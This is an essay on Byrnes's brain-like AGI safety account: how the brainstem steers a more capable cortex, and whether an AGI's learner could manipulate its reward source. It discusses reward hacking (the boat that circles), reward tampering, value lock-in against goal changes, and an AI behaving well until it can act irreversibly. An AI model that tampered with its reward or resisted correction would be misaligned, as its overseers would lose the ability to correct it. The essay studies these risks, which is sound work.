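# How the brainstem steers a more capable cortex, and whether brain-like AGI could keep its learner from manipulating its source of reward

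## The learning and steering parts of the brain

One influential account divides the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. The learning subsystem, mainly the cortex, is the larger of the two and learns from experience over an animal's life. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is largely specified by the genome. It runs reflexes such as swallowing and sends out the signals, such as pain, hunger and warmth, that train the learning subsystem. Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, set out this account in *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022), a series of fifteen posts that he has kept revising into 2026.

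If Byrnes is right, the brainstem sets the rewards for a cortex far more capable than itself, one that can learn calculus and plan a career. People do sometimes fool their source of reward, by taking drugs or drinking sweet drinks with no calories, but mostly they go on eating, resting and looking after their children. One might expect so capable a learner to fool the source more often, or to shut it off. Why the arrangement works as well as it does, and where it fails, is an open question. Byrnes asks it because he thinks engineers may one day build brain-like AGI, a general AI that learns and plans by the brain's principles. Its designers would have to write the reward function themselves, and he says nobody knows what they should write.

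### Rewards, values and plans

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error from a score called the reward. Someone new to a city who needs lunch every day does something similar when they try a place, notice how it went, and decide whether to go back.

The reward function is the rule that produces the score. The newcomer's reward function depends on hunger as well as taste, so the same bowl of soup scores high at noon and very low after a large meal.

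A value function is a learned forecast of the reward still to come from a given situation. In the usual notation, V(s) is the average of r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where s is the situation, the r's are the rewards at each later step, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. The newcomer's spirits rise outside the noodle shop, before any noodles have arrived, because the value function already predicts the reward of eating them. This forecast can differ from the reward that the reward function actually gives.

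Many systems divide the learner into an actor, which picks the next action, and a critic, which holds the value function and marks each outcome as better or worse than forecast. If a newcomer to a town buys a bad sandwich, the critic marks it as worse than forecast, and the actor becomes less likely to choose that street again. In model-based planning, the learner also has a model of how the world works and uses it to test actions before taking them. A newcomer who remembers that the noodle shop is closed on Mondays can rule it out without walking there.

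Byrnes thinks the brain runs a form of model-based reinforcement learning that nobody has yet written as software. In *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety series just finished* (2022), he adds that the closest known method is actor-critic reinforcement learning, but with many predictions made in parallel instead of a single value. Chen and Macosko (2026), in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, illustrate the role of the reward function with the chess program AlphaZero. Its reward function checks for checkmate and returns +1 to the winner and −1 to the loser. AlphaZero developed all of its superhuman strategy from this rule, though the rule itself contains no strategy.

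### Where the line falls

Byrnes, in *“Learning from scratch” in the brain* (2022), sorts the parts of the brain by whether they start out with any useful content. The learning side consists of the cortex, broadly defined to include the hippocampus (a structure for memory) and part of the amygdala; the striatum, a group of structures beneath the cortex; and the cerebellum, at the back of the skull. The cortex and striatum make up about 80% of the human brain by volume, and the cerebellum about 10%. The steering side consists of the hypothalamus (a small region at the base of the brain that regulates hunger, temperature and hormones), the brainstem (which joins the brain to the spinal cord) and a few smaller structures. Byrnes used to put the learning share at 96%, but in 2024 he removed the thalamus and the pallidum, two deep structures with mixed roles, and he now says "more than 90%".

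Byrnes defines a part of the brain as learning from scratch if its outputs at first help the animal no more often than chance would, and become useful only through learning within the animal's lifetime. A new flash drive is like this, as is an artificial neural network whose weights, the adjustable strengths of its connections, start at random values. The claim is weaker than "blank slate", because the genome still supplies the learning rule, the large-scale wiring and the speed at which each region learns. It is also compatible with many instincts. Byrnes imagines a bird whose brainstem can judge whether a song is good but has no instructions for singing one. The learning part of the brain practises until the brainstem judges the song good, and any naturalist would call the resulting song innate.

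Plasticity, a much broader concept than learning from scratch, is any lasting change in the brain that a specific trigger causes. The steering part has plenty of it. Byrnes cites 2020 work by Stagkourakis and colleagues on a circuit in the mouse hypothalamus that makes a mouse more aggressive the more fights it wins. Experience changes that circuit, but in effect it only updates a count of wins. A learning-from-scratch system may adjust millions of quantities and would probably work better with more, whereas it is unclear what it would even mean for the win counter to have a million.

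Each side also has its own sensory processing. Signals from the eyes go separately to the visual cortex and to the superior colliculus, a mostly innate visual centre at the top of the brainstem. The neuroscientist David Linden has cited this sort of duplication as an example of evolution's clumsy engineering, but Byrnes argues convincingly that innate reactions need innate detectors. For example, a dark blob growing in the upper part of a mouse's view often means a bird is coming down, and a brainstem circuit makes the mouse run away when it sees one. The visual cortex may well learn to detect growing blobs too, but which of its neurons do so depends on what that mouse has seen, so the genome can't specify in advance which ones to connect to the escape circuit.

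Innate detectors are crude, however. Adam Marblestone, who explains the theory in the magazine Asterisk, gives the example of making a mistake in front of a scientist one admires. The steering subsystem presumably helps produce the shame that follows, yet no innate circuit contains "scientist" or "respect". Byrnes proposes that learned circuits, which he calls Thought Assessors, predict from a person's current thoughts what the steering subsystem is about to do. If so, the steering subsystem gets much of its information about the world from the system it trains, which raises the worry that the learner could manipulate it.

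### How good the evidence is

The telencephalon, the front division of the brain, consists mostly of cortex and striatum. Byrnes gives its share of total brain volume as 22% in frogs, 45% in crocodiles, 51% in chickens, 77% in certain parrots, 79% in chimpanzees and 87% in humans. Volume is a rough measure, since parrots and songbirds have about twice as many neurons as primates with brains of the same mass, according to *Different ways of evolving tool-using brains in teleosts and amniotes*. Neuron counts follow a similar pattern, though. *The evolution of brain neuron numbers in amniotes* compared 251 species and found that birds and mammals independently evolved far more neurons than reptiles have. So clever animals have a lot of cortex, or of whatever they have in its place, but brain size cannot show whether that tissue starts out empty.

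Two 2023 atlases of the whole mouse brain sort cells into types by which genes are active in them. Langlieb, Sachdev and colleagues (2023), in *The molecular cytoarchitecture of the adult mouse brain*, sorted 4.4 million cell nuclei from 92 locations into 4,998 clusters, 97% of them neurons. They found the greatest variety in the midbrain, then the hypothalamus, then the pons and medulla, which are the lower parts of the brainstem. Yao, van Velthoven and colleagues (2023), in *A high-resolution transcriptomic and spatial atlas of cell types*, found 5,322 clusters. Of these, 517 are excitatory neurons of the entire cortex, including the hippocampus, and 1,431 belong to a group made up of the excitatory, serotonin and dopamine neurons of the midbrain and hindbrain.

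The steering regions have more types of neuron, even though the cortex and cerebellum have most of the neurons. Chen and Macosko, who both worked on the Langlieb atlas, suggest that this is because learning and steering regions grow differently. Learning regions grow by copying, so the number of neurons rises by orders of magnitude while the number of types barely changes, much as an engineer enlarges a neural network without rewriting its code. Steering regions grow by adding special-purpose parts, so the number of types rises faster than the number of neurons. Swallowing shows why they might need so many types. A circuit in the medulla has to activate dozens of head muscles in the right order while tracking breathing, so that food stays out of the airway, and a circuit built for that is of little use for anything else. There are hundreds of such behaviours, which makes the variety less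 surprising.

Chen and Macosko's account closely fits Byrnes's hypothesis, but they thank him for the idea, so their preprint applies his hypothesis to their data and should not count as independent support. Yao and colleagues saw the same contrast but suggest that the lower parts of the brain handle survival and have changed little over evolution, while cell types in the upper parts diversified faster. Chen and Macosko propose nearly the opposite, that the learning regions have a stable set of cell types while new ones are still appearing in the midbrain. Comparisons across species might show which account is right, but the primate data are incomplete. *A comprehensive spatio-cellular map of the human hypothalamus* lists 452 cell clusters, including supporting cells. *A marmoset brain cell census reveals regional specialization of cellular identities* reports tremendous cell variety in the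 hypothalamus and brainstem but sampled only small portions of either.

The cell-type counts are uncertain. *A brief history of somatostatin interneuron taxonomy* describes how the number of proposed types within one family of cortical neurons has doubled or tripled from study to study. Yao and colleagues warn that some of their clusters may not be true cell types. They also warn that they probably lost midbrain and hindbrain cells in preparation, which would make the real contrast larger than the one they measured. A bigger gap in the argument is that a region with few cell types could still hold innate knowledge in the pattern of its connections. The atlases are what one would expect if Byrnes were right, but they do not show that the cortex starts without innate knowledge.

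If the cortex does start empty, it can't help with anything an animal does well before the animal has had time to learn. In the 1970s Bjursten and colleagues removed the cortex from kittens and found that the grown cats still ate, drank and groomed themselves. This shows how much the rest of the brain can do, but not what a newborn cortex would have contributed. Byrnes cites a 2023 review in which Blumberg and Adolph argue that a human baby's cortex has no control over the eyes, face, head and limbs at birth and gains it slowly over the first year and beyond.

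Byrnes complains that experiments on newborns are easy to misinterpret. Newborns sometimes stick out their tongues when an adult does, and psychologists have argued for decades over whether this is imitation, because flashing lights and bursts of music have the same effect. Learning is also hard to rule out, since a three-month-old has already been awake for about four million seconds, and learning can begin in the womb.

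Byrnes also argues from the brain's wiring. The adult human cerebellum contains about 50 billion granule cells, tiny neurons that mix incoming signals in many combinations. A genome of less than a gigabyte can hardly specify every one of their connections, so he thinks the fine detail is random. Genetically identical fruit flies do differ in the equivalent wiring. If the mixing is random, the neurons that receive the mixed signals can only make use of them by learning. The argument is strongest for the cerebellum, where the mixing is best documented, and less secure for the cortex.

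Byrnes says his own experience of using the theory convinces him more than any of this evidence. For years, he says, he has assumed learning from scratch, used it to try to explain one fact of psychology after another, and kept succeeding. That is a fair reason for him to be confident, but a weaker one for anyone else. Marblestone, who is sympathetic to the theory, describes it in Asterisk as "far from validated in its details".

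### Who disagrees

Many evolutionary psychologists, such as Steven Pinker, Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, hold that evolution built specialised modules into the mind, including the cortex. Pinker argues for this in *The Blank Slate*. Joshua Tenenbaum and others who model thought as a kind of probabilistic program also think a baby's cortex already has useful structure that Byrnes says it must learn.

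Others describe "evolutionary pretraining", comparing the newborn cortex to a network that evolution has already trained and that needs only adjustment. Anthony Zador's 2019 paper *A critique of pure learning* similarly argues that animals are born with highly structured wiring and owe most of their behaviour to it. Byrnes objects that Zador treats the brain as a single unit. Even if the brain as a whole contains a lot of instinct, all of it could be in the brainstem, a possibility Zador's paper does not consider.

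A reader commenting on Byrnes's post asked why evolution wouldn't give the cortex a head start if it could. Edges have been around for as long as eyes, and cortical neurons in animals whose eyelids were sewn shut before they could see still respond selectively to edges at particular angles. Byrnes asked whether that would hold without retinal waves, the spontaneous activity in the eye that could serve as practice data before birth. The reader replied that blocking the waves disrupts the cortex about as badly as being born without eyes, which, if anything, supports Byrnes. The reader's other objection is harder to answer. A suitable innate learning rule could write innate information into the connections almost at once, and then "from scratch" would be true but would rule out very little.

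The dispute bears on manipulation because it concerns which parts of the brain motives can come from. Byrnes holds that even the desire for friendship or justice ultimately comes from the steering subsystem. In *A new version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety” is out!* (2026), he points out that researchers have found cell groups in the rodent hypothalamus for parenting as well as for aggression. He also argues that MuZero, a game-playing program, would act at random forever if its reward were fixed at zero, and would not start fighting for justice. The rodent evidence supports his view, but the MuZero argument works only if the cortex begins as empty as MuZero does, which Pinker's side denies. If they are right, some human goals may be in the learner from birth, and the steering subsystem, while still less capable than the learner, would be one of several sources of motives.

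People also confuse the two-subsystem account with the "triune brain", which Paul MacLean and Carl Sagan made famous in the 1960s and 70s. In that model, mammals evolved a limbic system on top of a reptile's brain, and the neocortex was added above both. This is wrong, because the earliest vertebrates already had forerunners of all three layers half a billion years ago. Even a fruit fly has a learning centre, the mushroom body. Byrnes and Chen and Macosko therefore divide the brain by how each part computes, not by its supposed age. They place the roots of compassion and curiosity in the steering subsystem alongside hunger, so they don't treat it as a set of base impulses that reason must control.

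### Goodharting, and four things "manipulation" can mean

A reward function is a measure, and pursuing a measure too hard tends to make it stop tracking what it was meant to measure, which is called Goodharting. Chen and Macosko give the example of refined sugar, which satisfies a drive that evolved for nutrition but supplies very little of it. They also describe a program trained on a boat-racing game, which learned to circle endlessly and collect power-ups because this scored more than winning the race. Another of their examples is caribou, which still migrate by day length although the plants they eat now come up earlier or later with the temperature. This case is better treated separately, because the mismatch came from a change in the environment and not from a learner exploiting a measure. Byrnes doubts that a learner can find clever solutions without ever finding loopholes, because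 he sees no difference in principle between the two.

Our working definition of manipulation is any learned behaviour or habit of thought that changes the steering signals without producing what they evolved or were designed to track. This covers at least four different acts, and we may learn little about one from evidence about another.

A learner can trigger an innate detector without the thing it normally detects. For example, an artificial sweetener sets off the response to sugar with no sugar present, even though the detector is working normally. The learner doesn't have to understand the brain or intend to deceive it. An animal only needs to notice that something tastes good and go back for more. The boat that went in circles is another example.

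A learner can also manage its own thoughts to gain or avoid a signal. For example, a man who dreads the dentist puts the appointment out of his mind and feels better, but his tooth keeps decaying. This is possible only because the steering subsystem reacts to thoughts as well as to sights and tastes.

Then there is altering the machinery, physically or chemically, with an electrode or a drug. Wireheading means acting on the reward signal or its machinery directly instead of on the things it normally rewards. Researchers call it reward tampering when an artificial agent does this by changing its reward function or that function's inputs. (The boundary with fooling a detector gets blurry when only the inputs change.)

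Finally, a learner can prevent changes to its goals. A woman who loves her work might refuse a medicine that would leave her contented but indifferent to it. Value lock-in is the point after which a learner can block any further change to its goals. Byrnes traces the general danger to preferences about the distant future. An agent with such preferences has reason to protect its ability to act on them later, which depends partly on keeping its present goals. Of the four acts, lock-in fits the definition of manipulation least well, because the signals the learner is getting now may all be accurate. It is also the only one that can leave the learner with less reward, since the woman might have been happier if she had taken the medicine.

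## Two exchanges that posed the problem, in 2020 and 2025

Readers of Byrnes's posts have twice asked him whether the learner could outwit the simpler system that rewards it. The 2020 question was about an AI built like a brain, and he agreed that the learner could do this and discussed how engineers might prevent it. When asked about the human brain in 2025, he doubted that the question made sense.

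### A cortex that outgrows its supervisor

In *Inner alignment in the brain*, Byrnes (2020) described a neocortex that learns and plans, and a "subcortex" that computes rewards and sends them to the neocortex. (He later moved the boundary between the two to where the previous section puts it.) In a footnote, he quotes Elon Musk, who called the cortex a computer on top of a "monkey brain" and said that the monkey brain does the steering.

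A commenter objected that this arrangement would break if the neocortex became much stronger. The neocortex could then probably find a way to trick or bypass the subcortex, either to collect more reward or to avoid future updates and so lock in its values.

The commenter called the weakness "non-robust to relative scale", a term from Garrabrant (2018), *Robustness to Scale*. Scott Garrabrant, an AI safety researcher, wanted people to ask whether any proposed AI would still work, or at least fail gracefully, if its capabilities changed. A design is robust to scaling up if it doesn't depend on the AI being too weak to find a disastrous shortcut. It is robust to scaling down if it can tolerate an AI weaker than the designers assumed, such as one that acts on poor predictions of what people would approve of. It is robust to relative scale if it doesn't depend on its parts being about equally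 powerful.

Garrabrant's example of this last kind is an AI in which one part suggests plans and another checks them for problems. If the suggester becomes much stronger than the checker, it may find plans that exploit the checker's weaknesses. This can happen even if the checker gets no worse. Suppose the checker wrongly passes one bad plan in a thousand. A suggester that can think of only ten plans will rarely find one of these mistakes, but one that searches through a million bad plans will find about a thousand, and some of those plans may score better than any sound plan.

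adamShimi, a reader of Garrabrant's post, doubted that relative scale is as fundamental as the other two. He argued that there is no general reason to expect the parts of an AI to differ much in power, especially if engineers train them in the same way. That is fair for many designs, but the brain is close to the worst case, because evolution changes the steering subsystem far more slowly than the cortex learns. An engineer who wrote a reward function by hand and kept adding computing power to the learner would create the same imbalance much faster.

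Vertebrates give some reason to think the arrangement can work at different scales. The telencephalon takes up far more of the brain in humans than in frogs, yet both animals manage to feed themselves. But that share rose over a very long time, and natural selection acted on the steering subsystem throughout. The comparison doesn't show what would happen in the commenter's case, where the learner grows tenfold and the steering subsystem stays the same.

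Byrnes accepted the objection completely. He replied that without careful effort, the default result is value lock-in. At some point the neocortex part becomes clever enough to undermine the subcortex part, and everyone has to hope that the neocortex part has good values at that moment. He hoped that designers could either make the supervisor stronger or give the learner a motive not to undermine it, but he wasn't at all confident in either approach. A learner might start out willing to accept correction and lose that willingness after learning something that changed its whole picture of the world. Byrnes called this his go-to example of a safety problem that may have no solution.

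The learner in the second hope differs from one that simply wants whatever its supervisor rewards, though the two are easy to confuse. *Mesa-Optimizers vs “Steered Optimizers”* (Byrnes, 2020) suggests that the closest human equivalent of wanting whatever is rewarded is hedonism, which Byrnes doesn't want to build into an AGI. A hedonist who found a way to get the reward without the usual work would presumably take it.

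Another commenter pointed out that an engineer wants the reward to win over whatever goals the learner has picked up, whereas a person identifies with those goals and may want to protect them from the reward. Byrnes had mixed feelings. If he tries a new food and loves it, his goals have changed, and he counts that as a delightful part of life. But he would be reluctant to read nihilistic philosophers if he thought they might make him stop caring about the future. Such reluctance is a small, ordinary step toward value lock-in, and it doesn't require any hostility between a cortex and a brainstem.

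### What would failure look like?

The second exchange began with a reader's response to *Foom & Doom 2* (Byrnes, 2025), which argued that brain-like AGI would be ruthless by default. Byrnes says chatbots get most of their behaviour, including some human decency, from imitating human text. He argues that a brain-like AGI would instead get its desires from its reward function, and would have no decency unless its designers managed to write it into that function. The reader asked whether a language model could act as the judge and hand out the rewards.

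The reader noted that people usually assume a judge has to be roughly as smart as whatever it judges, or it will get tricked. Yet the human brainstem "clearly manages to supervise something a lot smarter than it is". Perhaps this is because the two are parts of the same agent. But that explanation didn't satisfy the reader, who asked why the learning subsystem doesn't learn to trick the steering subsystem, or whether it does.

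Byrnes asked in reply what it would look like for the brainstem to fail at this. It's a good question, because "clearly" implies that we could recognise a failure. If failure means that people stop eating and sleeping, the brainstem hardly ever fails, but evolution would have removed most of the people in whom it did. If failure means that people get around a drive, it fails all the time, as when they take caffeine or the appetite drug Ozempic, both of which Byrnes mentioned.

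The reader chose a standard between these two. They expected a real failure to look like Goodharting, in which the learning subsystem finds and exploits odd weaknesses in the steering subsystem without drugs or other technology. One candidate was a Taylor Swift poster on a bedroom wall, which may set off some innate visual detector even though she isn't there. But the reader set this example aside because making a poster takes many people, and the question was what a single learning subsystem can do.

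Leaving out technology makes the brainstem look better at steering the cortex than it is. People who develop drugs and print posters use their learning subsystems to do it, and they often sell to someone who wants the reward. A capable AGI would presumably use technology too, so the comparison should include it. At most, the human record without technology shows that the steering subsystem can steer a learner that has few tools.

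The reader also pointed out that any visual detector makes mistakes, and a toy spider dangling on a string may well fool the one in the brainstem. This rarely matters because real spiders don't try hard to exploit the detector's flaws, and the cortex usually doesn't either. So perhaps a flawed language model could work as part of an AGI's steering subsystem, provided that the learner seldom optimised against it directly. But a learner does optimise against anything that affects its reward, and the language model could be shielded from this pressure only by having less influence on what the learner does.

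### One agent or two

Byrnes's main answer was that neither subsystem is a self-contained agent with goals, so we shouldn't talk as if it were. If he is right, it may make no more sense to ask why the cortex doesn't deceive the brainstem than to ask why a car's engine doesn't deceive its steering wheel.

The argument is roughly that deception, in the ordinary sense, takes someone with an aim and someone else to mislead, and the brain contains neither. On Byrnes's account, the learning subsystem can't keep hold of a thought unless the steering subsystem rates it well, so it has no private plans that it could pursue against the steering subsystem. The steering subsystem is a fairly simple machine that turns inputs into outputs, with no understanding of the world or itself and no goals for the future.

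In an example from Byrnes that severely tests this view, someone thinks "I am going to surgically alter my own steering subsystem". Learned circuits reduce the thought to a set of predictions. The steering subsystem applies its innate rules to them and may rate the thought as excellent and worth acting on. Byrnes says that anyone who sees this as the learning subsystem outwitting the steering subsystem has misunderstood him, and he would rather they pictured the two subsystems as gears in one machine.

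I think this successfully disposes of the idea of two minds at war. A hunger striker may feel that their wish for freedom is really them, while their hunger is an urge from outside, and it is tempting to put the first in the cortex and the second in the brainstem. Byrnes argues that both come ultimately from innate drives, which happen to be pulling in different directions. This also removes one reason to expect a rebellion, since the cortex would have no motives of its own to rebel for. (That step assumes that the cortex starts out without motives, which evolutionary psychologists like Pinker deny.)

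But in the surgery example, the person's innate rules gave a good rating to a plan that will remove those same rules. Whether or not we call this outwitting, the signals may afterwards stop tracking what they evolved to track. For someone designing an AGI, that is the problem, and it remains even if the system that rewrites its own reward function is a single agent.

A learner can also find weaknesses in whatever scores it without intending to, as the boat that went in circles shows. The reader saw this. They agreed that the two subsystems become an agent only together, through learning, and withdrew the word "supervise", but they still expected the learner to find such weaknesses. I don't think Byrnes's reply about agents answers this version of the question.

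Value lock-in also remains possible. In the 2020 comments, Byrnes wrote that the neocortex creates explicit goals, such as getting out of debt, and plans how to reach them. Subcortical rewards influence these goals but don't fully determine them, so he thought the learner's goals could diverge from what the reward was for. These goals do seem to belong to the whole person, as the one-agent view holds, but that person can still foresee that a future reward would change their goals and take steps to avoid it, as Byrnes would with the nihilists.

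### Why a small critic might be enough

After withdrawing "supervise", the reader asked how the steering subsystem can "act as the critic for" a learner with roughly ten times its volume. The steering subsystem is closer to a reward function than to a critic, because a critic is itself learned, and Byrnes places the brain's version of it in the striatum. A reward function can be far simpler than the learner, as AlphaZero's is. Even if AlphaZero became a thousand times better at chess, it could satisfy its checkmate rule only by winning.

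The difference in size doesn't by itself predict trouble, and it matters less than how easily the signal can diverge from what it is supposed to track and how hard the learner searches for ways to separate the two. Checkmate always means a win, for example, but food can easily be sweet without being nutritious.

The reader was thinking of generative adversarial networks, or GANs, in which two neural networks train against each other. A generator makes fake images, and a discriminator classifies images as real or fake. Training changes the generator so that the discriminator makes more mistakes, and changes the discriminator so that it makes fewer. As the reader said, this works only while the two are fairly evenly matched. If one wins nearly every time, both stop improving. On this analogy, a ten-to-one mismatch should have kept the brain from working.

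The GAN analogy supports the reader on one point, since the generator fools the discriminator even though neither network is an agent with goals. In other respects the analogy exaggerates the danger. A generator can only make fakes, so fooling the discriminator is its only way to score. A hungry animal can find real food, which is usually easier than finding something that only seems like food to the brainstem. A generator also receives detailed information about how each change to an image would affect the discriminator's output, while an animal learns little more than that the last mouthful tasted good. The reader conceded that GANs may not be a great analogy, and I agree.

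As the reader remarked, it is still striking that evolution didn't enlarge the steering subsystem to keep pace with the cortex. They wondered whether the size of the genome was the reason. Chen and Macosko's account of how the two sides grow gives this some support. The human cortex has doubled in size compared with that of chimpanzees in only about six million years, mainly because the cells that produce cortical neurons multiplied more, which takes very little new design information. More copies of a steering circuit would protect it against injury and noise but wouldn't give it new abilities, so each improvement has to evolve separately.

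This plausibly explains why the steering subsystem is small, but it can't explain why a small one works, and if anything it makes that more puzzling. It's also unclear how tight the limit is, since Chen and Macosko think the midbrain is still gaining new cell types.

The reader also suggested that evolution had time to fix the faults. They supposed that the two subsystems were once about equal in size and took many millions of years to reach a ratio of ninety to ten. Any animal that found a seriously harmful way to fool its steering subsystem would have left fewer descendants. If so, old loopholes should be rare and new ones common, which is roughly what we see. Besides sugar, Chen and Macosko list addictive substances, sedentary entertainment and social media as exploiting drives that haven't had time to adapt. They also suggest that opposing drives check one another, which would limit the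 damage from fooling any one of them.

The reader added that much of the growth of the human cortex happened in the last few million years, so some of the old faults may still be there. Evolution would also not have removed any loophole that didn't reduce the number of surviving offspring, however much unearned reward it gave. I find debugging the most convincing of the reader's explanations, but it is hard to test because nobody can observe the animals that failed.

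A commenter elsewhere on the forum LessWrong has pointed out that the two subsystems also share a body, so neither can live without the other. Someone who switched off their brainstem would stop breathing. This would make the crudest kind of tampering very rare, but it does not protect an AGI, whose hardware would keep running even if the AGI deleted its reward function.

Engineers can also run a system, watch for bad behaviour, change the reward function and try again. In *Foom & Doom 2* Byrnes argues that this will eventually fail with powerful AIs, because such an AI might behave well until it could do something irreversible, and by the time anyone saw the fault it would be too late to correct it. Evolution could correct such a fault even if it killed many animals, because others would survive.

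The reader's last suggestion was that the steering subsystem uses some of the learner's capacity. *Inner alignment in the brain* contains an early version of this idea. When someone imagines a spider, the cortex produces a weak form of the bodily reaction that a real spider would cause. The subcortex can detect this reaction, which gives it some information about what the cortex is thinking about. Byrnes has since rejected the training rule he proposed there but kept the idea that learned predictions inform the steering subsystem. If the brain works this way, comparing volumes is misleading, because the smaller part's evaluations depend partly on the larger part.

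Borrowing gives the steering subsystem far more information than it could get by itself, but makes it depend on the system it is supposed to correct. It can either override a learned prediction or defer to it. Byrnes has agreed with another reader that while it defers on whether a thought is good or bad, basically all the information that guides the next thought comes from the learning side. The steering subsystem's main safeguard is the ground-truth signal, which corrects a Thought Assessor after the event. This should work well when the signal arrives quickly, but much less well when it arrives late or never.

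### Should evolution's success reassure us?

Some people draw an optimistic conclusion from all this. In another LessWrong discussion, about how well evolution had given people a drive for social status, one commenter noted that it had also given them romantic love, curiosity and altruism. The commenter argued that if something as unintelligent as the brain's innate machinery can instil all of these, a weak supervisor may be good enough. Overseeing a smarter system would then either not be difficult or become so only when the gap between the two was ridiculously large. The commenter added that AI designers have many more tools than evolution had, and was extremely optimistic for that reason.

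The reply was that most of these are drives, not goals. A curious person does whatever seems interesting, usually without planning to maximise their curiosity, and doesn't need to have the concept. Status is different, because people learn what it is, and some then use all their intelligence to get more of it, sometimes for decades. Designers would want an AGI to care about human welfare as a goal, as these people care about status. According to the reply, altruism does work like this for some people, but they are a very small fraction, which is too low a success rate to rely on.

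I think the reply is right about what the evidence covers, but the optimist still has some support, because status does seem to be a case in which crude innate signals produced a lasting goal that people pursue intelligently. Byrnes says in *Foom & Doom 2* that the relevant parts of the human reward function are probably not very complicated, and that humans at least sometimes have good values. He is much more cautious about whether designers could get the values they wanted. In 2020 he gave language as an example of the brain's design working almost every time, since nearly every child learns to speak, with the help of what he believes is an innate system that marks human speech as important. But he thought humans and animals give no strong evidence either way about whether a similar design could make a learner reliably pursue goals chosen in advance.

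There is also a selection effect. Every animal alive today descends from animals whose steering subsystems worked well enough for them to reproduce. We would therefore find mostly working brains even if designs of this kind usually fail.

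## How an innate fear of spiders spreads to the idea of a spider

Someone who hears that there is a spider on the wall behind them may tense up before they turn round to look. Their steering subsystem speeds up their heart in response to a sentence in a language they had to learn, even though it has no way to represent sentences or walls.

In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, Byrnes explains how the fear of spiders spreads using Thought Assessors, the learned circuits that predict what the steering subsystem is about to do. He calls this part of his theory "rock-solid in my mind", unlike the account of social feelings that he builds on it. The innate rules that produce reward rely partly on these predictions, so a learner that could make the predictions false and keep them false could change its own reward.

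### Why the genome cannot point to a concept

As with the mouse's visual cortex and its escape circuit, the genome can't connect the neurons for "spider" to the ones that speed up the heart, because which neurons come to represent spiders depends on what each person learns. Byrnes pictures the cortex's knowledge as a huge collection of unlabelled entries, such as "pattern 387294 implies pattern 579823". Asterisk's *The sweet lesson of neuroscience* treats this as a version of what the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad named the symbol grounding problem, the question of how symbols get connected to the things they stand for.

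An innate detector, like the mouse's for growing blobs, avoids the problem because it doesn't use concepts, and it works from birth. *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 4. The short-term predictor* compares such a detector with a learned one, for an animal that needs to flinch before something hits it in the face. A learned circuit needs a few painful experiences first, but it can then use cues that no ancestor met, such as a shout of "Fore!" or the low ceiling of a particular cave. It can also use learned knowledge, such as knowing that you're on a golf course. Byrnes thinks the brain uses both kinds.

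A commenter suggested, as a compromise, that evolution sets some of the learned circuit's connections in advance and experience then adjusts them. Byrnes would bet against this in humans, though he recalled that some output neurons in the fruit fly's learning centre receive signals that seem to bypass the random mixing, and so might do slightly better than chance from birth. He added that this would hardly matter to his argument, because the circuit would still need a supervisor and nearly everything in the adult version would still come from learning. He is right at least about concepts like golf, which evolution could not have prepared anyone for.

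### From a moving shape to a word

Suppose a child who has never seen a spider is daydreaming about Taylor Swift when a spider runs across the floor. On Byrnes's account, innate circuits in the superior colliculus compare signals from the eyes with simple patterns of blobs and motion. A match triggers physiological arousal, such as a faster heartbeat and tense muscles. The matching is crude, so a centipede or a toy on a string can also trigger it, while a venomous spider that sits still may not.

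A human spider detector is much less well documented than the mouse's detector for looming shapes. All vertebrates have a superior colliculus, according to a review by Isa and colleagues, though it differs with the senses each lineage relies on, and its role shifted as mammals evolved a cerebral cortex. In *Fast Detector/First Responder*, Soares, Maior and colleagues (2017) reviewed a fast visual pathway through it in primates. According to the editorial *Limbic-Brainstem Roles in Perception, Cognition, Emotion, and Behavior*, they proposed that this pathway evolved to respond quickly to things like snakes and angry or fearful faces. Spiders are a reasonable addition to that list, but Byrnes isn't certain that the calculation happens in the superior colliculus. It could happen in the neighboring parabigeminal nucleus.

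The detector also turns the child's eyes and head toward the spider, which shifts the child's attention and interrupts the daydream about Taylor Swift. Byrnes considers this interruption important because a Thought Assessor learns from whatever the child is thinking about when the reaction comes. Without the interruption, the child might learn to be alarmed by Taylor Swift.

The Thought Assessor for arousal receives signals from many cortical neurons and uses them to predict the level of arousal. Perhaps 0.3 seconds later, the steering subsystem sends back the level it actually produced. Inputs that were active just before the reaction gain influence over future predictions, and inputs that prove useless lose it. This works without labels, as long as certain neurons tend to be active when spiders are around.

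Let p be the prediction, from 0 for calm to 1 for the full reaction, let g be the ground-truth signal, and let α be the learning rate, a number between 0 and 1. After each event the prediction moves part of the way toward the truth:

p ← p + α(g − p)

With α = 0.5 and a starting prediction of 0, the first spider raises p to 0.5, the second to 0.75 and the third to 0.875. If only half of the alarms turn out to be real, p hovers around 0.5, because the rule pulls it toward the average. Byrnes observes that dreading a spider is usually milder than meeting one, and this averaging may be one reason. The error g − p also carries more information than a reward, because it gives the direction and size of the mistake, while a reward of −1 would indicate only that something had gone badly.

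The 2026 revision of Byrnes's *Neuroscience of human social instincts* reproduces an objection that this rule should spread fear much too widely. If a spider lands on an old exercise bike in a dark basement, why doesn't the victim become afraid of exercise bikes? Byrnes replied that the victim does, very slightly. A single event makes the bike, the basement and the lighting each weak evidence of danger, probably too weak to notice when only one of them is present.

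A simple calculation supports his claim. Suppose the victim has five things in mind (the spider, the bike, the basement, the dim light and a musty smell), and the prediction rises from 0 to 0.5. If the five share the correction equally, each gets 0.1. A different bike in a bright gym now produces a prediction of 0.1, but the same bike in the same basement produces 0.4 with no spider present. If the victim then meets nine more spiders, each in completely new surroundings, the spider's share rises to about 0.65, while no other share exceeds 0.1.

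After that, the fear no longer requires a real spider. The neurons for "spider" become active when someone reads the word, remembers the basement or hears a warning about a spider on the wall behind them, and the Thought Assessor responds to those neurons as it did before. The steering subsystem has no evidence of its own about what is on the wall, so it acts on the prediction, and the heart speeds up. Byrnes calls predictions of this kind self-fulfilling prophecies.

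### Overriding a prediction, or deferring to it

In this model, the steering subsystem treats a prediction in one of two ways. In override mode, it imposes ground truth by producing whatever reaction its innate rules call for and sending that back as g. In defer-to-predictor mode, it produces the reaction that the Thought Assessor predicted and sends the prediction back as g. Byrnes says the clean switch is a simplification and the real arrangement is probably a weighted average of the two.

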